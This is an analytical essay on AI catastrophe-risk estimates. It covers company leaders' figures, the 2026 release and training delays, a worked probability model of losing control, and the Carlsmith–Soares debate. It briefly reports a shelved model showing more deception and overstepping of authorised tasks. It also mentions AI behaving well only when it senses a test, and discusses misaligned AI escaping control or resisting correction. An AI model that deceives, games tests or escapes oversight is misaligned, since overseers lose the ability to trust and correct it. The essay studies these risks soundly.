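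The size of the lead therefore matters a great deal. Amodei says it is rarely more than six to 12 months, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). But he said in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By his figures, democracies can't safely take that long unless their lead grows or China slows down too.

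He wants the United States to do both, keeping its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which could lengthen its lead, while seeking an agreement with China on AI safety. Anthropic has argued that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it. The two aims may conflict, since China has less reason to cooperate on safety with a country that is openly trying to hold it back.

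Bessent's argument is also weaker than he suggests, because it only counts against delays longer than the American lead. A six-week delay would use up about a quarter of a six-month lead. In *America First*, mtslive asks whether the United States could slow AI development on its own, since no other country can currently produce a frontier model. If Chinese developers progress partly by copying American models, slowing American development would slow them too.

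The two governments have at least begun to talk. After a summit in September the United States announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. In November Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen and said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). A hotline could stop an accident from turning into a conflict, but it wouldn't show either government how fast the other was training its models, which both would need to know for a joint slowdown.

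### What have the companies held back?

On the day Amodei published his September essay, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know they were just making another attempt to get regulation that suited them. Both companies had held back some work by then, and they have since held back more.

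| When in 2026 | Company | What it held back | For how long | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By July | Anthropic | All access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Several weeks | US export controls |
| By July | OpenAI | Full release of GPT-5.6 | Delayed, then split into restricted tiers | Government concern about its capabilities |
| July | OpenAI | Some training and testing of its strongest models | Past 18 August for some jobs | Attack on Hugging Face |
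| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November | Poor results in alignment tests |
| November | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks, to January | More time for security and alignment |
| November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until its filters against misuse improve | Misuse |
| From November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days | Recursive self-improvement |

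Fortune reported that the government forced the earliest two delays. They are the clearest evidence that someone can stop a frontier model quickly, since Anthropic had to withdraw two models at once. Critics complained that the process lacked rules and transparency, but it didn't require a treaty.

OpenAI voluntarily shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported that the model fell short of the company's alignment standards, with more deception and more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. This is good evidence that a company will give up a planned release when its own tests go badly, but weaker evidence of what a company will do when the tests look fine.

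Withholding a release also doesn't necessarily slow capabilities development, because staff may still be able to use the model to build the next one. In the table, only OpenAI's July pause and Anthropic's training delay and 14-day wait clearly slow development. The longest fixed delay among them is six weeks, a small part of the year or two that Amodei wants. He calls six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

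Anthropic seems to be using the time. It said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and Parekh reports that over 100 technical staff, including some of its most senior capability researchers, are moving to safety and security work. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also writes that the pause in releases is meant to let safety measures keep up with development.

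Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on 19 November, and its shares rose almost 16 percent on the day Amodei announced the delays. One day's trading proves little, but it hardly supports the view that shareholders would never tolerate a slowdown. Altman has been more cautious about taking on public shareholders. He said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

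Anthropic has also weakened its commitments. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral promises to pause, and its June statement made a pause conditional on other developers pausing too. Its policy includes a warning threshold called "dramatically accelerated progress". Anthropic meets this threshold if capabilities advance at twice their fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. The company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks METR's findings show that it already has.

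The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement that all three leaders signed, cited the February decision in a new statement on 18 November. The Center called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Signatories of the new statement included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

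Amodei gave his fullest defence of Anthropic's strategy 12 days later. He said the company had repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He also argued that a leading company can start a "race to the top". He said that when new recruits choose Anthropic for some responsible practice and tell the companies they turned down, those companies soon become interested in the practice too.

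Mowshowitz replies that a company trying to lead on safety by leading on capability makes its rivals race on both. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that being ahead also accelerates the field. He adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. If he is right, Anthropic could let OpenAI get a few months ahead and keep much of its influence over how the industry behaves.

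## Which premise moves the figure most?

Someone who expects AGI and puts the risk of catastrophe at 25 percent is guessing how hard alignment is, whether developers will notice problems early, and whether they will hold back a dangerous system. Simple arithmetic suggests that the two guesses about developers affect the estimate far more than the date of AGI does, and probably more than the difficulty of alignment. The speed at which AI improves itself may matter most, because it affects all the other factors.

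Amodei rejected the picture of "grim cosmic dice" and argued that the risk depends on people's choices. If he is right, a forecast of AI risk is largely a forecast of how people will behave.

### Careful and careless futures

If Amodei is right about this, his 25 percent must be an average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that catastrophe is 5 percent likely if people develop AI carefully and 60 percent likely if they don't:

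Total risk = (chance of care × 5 percent) + (chance of carelessness × 60 percent)

The total is 25 percent, the top of Amodei's range, when the chance of care is about 64 percent, and 10 percent, the bottom, when it is about 91 percent. Doubts about how people will behave could therefore account for his whole range without any doubts about the technology. Someone who reasons this way expects the risk to be either 5 or 60 percent, not a figure in between, but isn't sure which.

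Amodei's critics mostly dispute the 5 percent. Mowshowitz agrees that careless developers could make the risks much worse, but he considers even Anthropic's idea of good practice "woefully inadequate". He thinks Amodei has to believe that good practice and moderate caution are enough, because Anthropic's strategy would otherwise be unjustified. If that kind of careful development still carried a 40 percent risk, the total risk could not be as low as 25 percent, even if every developer were that careful.

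The total also depends on how much effort counts as careful. Greenblatt puts the risk of takeover at 7 percent in his best scenario and 75 percent in his worst. If being careful means the best scenario and being careless means the worst, a total of 25 percent requires about a 74 percent chance of the best one. But that scenario allows about ten years of preparation, so anyone who expects much less time and still reaches 25 percent this way must think that less effort would make AI fairly safe.

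### Would a higher risk make people more careful?

Pichai, Google's chief executive, thinks humanity would rally against the risk if it were high. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, who put his own p(doom) at about 10 percent, Pichai said a large organisation can achieve almost anything if everyone in it works towards the same goal, but it is "very tough to organize all of humanity that way". He thought a high p(doom) would eventually unite people like this, and called this a "self-modulating aspect", according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*.

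The transcript is inconsistent about whether he called the underlying risk high. In the full conversation he does, but in an excerpt at the top he says his optimism "doesn't mean" he thinks so. The full version makes more sense, because he immediately adds that he has faith in humanity to meet the challenge.

Pichai's argument has the odd consequence that frightening news could be a reason to lower a risk estimate. Suppose the chance that people take care is 50 percent while the danger seems remote, and 90 percent once everybody can see it. With a risk of 5 percent with care and 60 percent without it, the total risk then falls from about 33 percent to about 11 percent. But people have to see the danger in time, and AI that behaves well whenever it picks up signs of a test makes the danger harder to see. People may also do less if they are confident that everyone else will respond.

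In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith suggests that serious AI failures could lead to product recalls, new laws and even worldwide bans. He points out that a few nuclear accidents greatly reduced the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, perhaps by more than was sensible.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares called the coronavirus a 10-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics and predicted that the world still wouldn't ban gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. He said that only a handful of academics defended that research, whereas enormous businesses wanted AI. Carlsmith found the example "fairly compelling" but answered that Chernobyl and Three Mile Island were much smaller disasters and still had large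 effects.

The response to the attack on Hugging Face doesn't fit either view very well. Congress had a bill before it within two weeks, but by early December there was still no federal limit on the speed of development.

### A worked example

In November, Amodei wrote that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". Those three factors suggest a rough calculation. The numbers below are illustrative, and no company leader has published a calculation like this.

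Assume that AGI arrives, and that people lose control of it only if all of these things go wrong:

- The AI is seriously misaligned (60 percent likely).
- Developers don't catch and correct the problem in earlier, weaker systems (50 percent).
- Nobody holds the dangerous system back (50 percent).

The chance of losing control is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 15 percent. Catastrophe could also come by other routes, such as an engineered pandemic or a dictator with obedient AI. Suppose these add up to a 12 percent chance and are independent of loss of control. The chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is 0.85 × 0.88, or about 75 percent, so the total risk is about 25 percent.

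| Change to the example | Loss of control | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 15% | 25% |
| Serious misalignment is 90 percent likely | 22.5% | 32% |
| Earlier systems never reveal the problem in time | 30% | 38% |
| Nobody ever holds a system back | 30% | 38% |
| Earlier systems reveal nothing and nobody holds back | 60% | 65% |
| Other routes to catastrophe are twice as likely | 15% | 35% |
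| Alignment always succeeds | 0% | 12% |

The date of arrival matters much less. If AGI has a 90 percent chance of arriving, the total risk of catastrophe is about 23 percent, and raising that chance to 100 percent adds only about 2.5 points.

Losing one safeguard adds 13 points, but losing both adds 40. Failing to catch a system's faults early is survivable half the time if developers can still hold the system back. Without either safeguard, every seriously misaligned AGI escapes control.

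But the ranking depends on the starting numbers. In the example, early correction and holding back each fail half the time, so either chance of failure can at most double. Misalignment is already 60 percent likely, so its probability can rise by at most two-thirds, and making it certain would bring the total only to 34 percent. Someone who thought alignment was probably easy but had little faith in the safeguards might put the chance of misalignment at 30 percent and the chance that each safeguard fails at 90 percent. The difficulty of alignment would then matter most.

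Perfect alignment would also leave the total at 12 percent, almost half of what it was, because the other routes would remain.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives another formula of this kind. It starts with the chance that transformative AI arrives and the chance that it takes over. Doom then follows if the AI is misaligned, or if it is aligned but won't accept correction. A takeover by an aligned AI that people can still correct counts as a good outcome, with enormous economic growth. None of the formula's four probabilities is about developers slowing down, so it is less useful for estimating how much a slowdown would help.

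### Why multiplying the steps can mislead

The worked example is easy to get wrong because each probability has to assume that the earlier failures have already happened. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes Yudkowsky's explanation of this mistake, which uses an estimate by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver listed six hurdles Donald Trump had to clear to win the 2016 Republican nomination and gave him an even chance at each, which works out to less than 2 percent overall. But a candidate who has cleared four hurdles is probably stronger than Silver first thought, and should have a better than even chance at the fifth.

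In the worked example, the 50 percent has to be the chance of holding back when the AI is misaligned and nobody has noticed, which is when companies are least likely to hold back. OpenAI might well have released GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, if its alignment tests had missed the problem. If nobody holds back in 80 percent of such cases, the chance of losing control is 24 percent and the total is 33 percent.

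A more serious problem is the assumption that early correction and holding back are separate safeguards, either of which is enough. Noticing a fault may be useless unless developers stop to fix it, and stopping may be useless unless they know what to fix. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI needed to do both. If control always requires both, the safeguards succeed only a quarter of the time. The chance of losing control is then 0.6 × 0.75, or 45 percent. The total is about 52 percent, twice the original, even though the three probabilities are the same.

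The same difficulty affects technical safeguards. Many safety researchers favour "defence in depth", which means using several imperfect protections in the hope that one works when another fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven alignment techniques across seven ways they could fail, to see how much their weaknesses overlap. If all seven techniques failed under the same conditions, using them together would be no safer than using one.

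### Carlsmith's six steps and Soares's reply

The best-known argument about this method concerns Carlsmith's report. He estimated the chance that AI seeking power for itself causes an existential catastrophe by 2070, and multiplied these probabilities, each assuming the ones above it:

| What has to happen | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| Developers can afford to build AI that plans strategically and beats people at tasks that bring power | 65% |
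| They have strong reasons to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to make than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Unsafe versions seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| Nearly everyone permanently loses power to them | 40% |
| This ruins humanity's long-term prospects | 95% |

The result is about 5 percent. A year later, Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. He never put much weight on the exact figure. When he tried low and high values for the six steps, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. He wrote that even his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent with his mood.

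Soares put the risk at 77 percent or more. He and Carlsmith disagreed about the substance. In a shorter, three-step version of the argument, Soares gave alignment problems a 95 percent chance and Carlsmith gave them 35. But Soares also thought the method pushed the answer down, because people like to sound reasonably uncertain and so give each step a probability near 50 percent. Six steps at 50 percent multiply to less than 2 percent, and three multiply to 12.5 percent, whatever the subject. He suspected that Carlsmith's 5 percent came more from the number of steps than from anything about AI.

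Carlsmith had anticipated some of this, and had written the shorter version partly as a check. It also came to about 5 percent. He had also restated the argument in terms of survival, and the chance of survival came to about 95 percent. Soares replied that the restatement didn't help, because in it humanity survives if any one of several things goes right. He suggested a version in which several things all have to go right. For example, humanity might need 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. If the chances of these are 50, 75 and 60 percent, the chance of survival is only 22.5 percent. He didn't offer these as his own estimates.

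Carlsmith answered that survival clearly doesn't require all three, since people might manage with less time, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. He thought multiplying the probabilities is right for claims that really do have many parts, such as a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. The skill is in dividing an argument where its real uncertainties are. He wrote that when one cause affects several steps, a good argument makes that cause a separate step.

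Soares is right that the number of steps can bias an estimate, and the worked example has this weakness. Its three inputs are all near 50 percent, and their product of 15 percent is close to the 12.5 percent he warned about. Carlsmith's remedy of finding the shared cause is better, because it can fix the problem and changing the number of steps doesn't. He named a very fast takeoff as one candidate.

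### When progress speeds up

Rapid recursive self-improvement could weaken all three parts of the worked example at once. Existing alignment methods may no longer suit the new systems, developers would have less time to find faults, and holding back would be harder because a lead of a few months would matter more. Carlsmith says in his report that the same lead in calendar time could give a company, or a misaligned AI, a larger absolute advantage.

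Soares adds that fast progress could remove the warnings that people are counting on. He thinks AI might go from too weak to do much harm to able to kill everyone so quickly that it never causes a trillion-dollar disaster that people survive. Carlsmith was sympathetic and said he had been thinking of revising his fifth step for this reason.

To include speed in the worked example, suppose that fast and slow progress are equally likely, and that the average chance of each failure is the same as before:

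| | Fast progress | Slow progress | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious misalignment | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Developers don't catch it earlier | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Nobody holds the system back | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Loss of control | 51% | 2% | 26% |
| Total, with a 12 percent risk from other routes | 57% | 13% | 35% |

The average probability of each of the three failures hasn't changed, but the total has risen from 25 to 35 percent because the failures now tend to happen together. In the slow future one safeguard nearly always works, while in the fast future all of them often fail. A forecaster who estimated each failure separately and multiplied the averages would miss this increase.

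Evidence about how fast AI will improve would also change the total more than evidence about any one safeguard. Someone who became 80 percent sure of fast progress would raise their estimate from 35 to about 48 percent. Speed is a separate question from when AGI arrives, because AGI could come early and then improve slowly, which is roughly what Altman hoped for in 2023. METR's estimate that AI has already accelerated one company's research is more worrying for what it implies about speed than for what it implies about when AGI will arrive.

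Some connections between catastrophes can lower the total risk. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn against using a single formula for every kind of AI catastrophe, and note that the same institutions may be needed both to prevent a disaster and to recover from one. A weak government might fail to stop both a runaway AI and an engineered pandemic. The two catastrophes would then tend to occur in the same futures, leaving more futures with neither. In the original example, the total would be 27 percent if loss of control and the other catastrophes never coincided, but 15 percent if the others happened only in futures where people also lost control.

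Pichai describes another helpful connection, in which obvious misalignment makes people more willing to hold back. This helps least when progress is fast, because people have little time to react.

### Which premise does each leader rely on?

Amodei has written the most, so his reasoning is the easiest to reconstruct. In January he relied mainly on alignment by experiment, and by November he also relied on a slowdown. He doesn't say in his essays how much each contributes to his 25 percent. His range stayed the same while his argument changed, which suggests that he never calculated it from premises like these.

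Altman's statements rely most on correction in steps, the policy he set out in 2023. Windows Central reports that he also expected AGI to "whoosh by" within five years. That is reassuring only if the more dangerous systems after AGI arrive slowly enough for people to keep correcting mistakes. It is hard to say how much this explains his "very low" estimate of extinction, since he gave TMZ no reasons for it. OpenAI's decision to shelve a model in September suggests that the company, at least, now relies on holding back too.

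Hassabis relies most explicitly on having enough time, since he called technical safety "very tractable" only on that condition. In the worked example, the total would be 12 percent if developers always held back when they needed to, and 38 percent if they never did. His statement is evidence that this condition matters a great deal to him, but not evidence for either figure.
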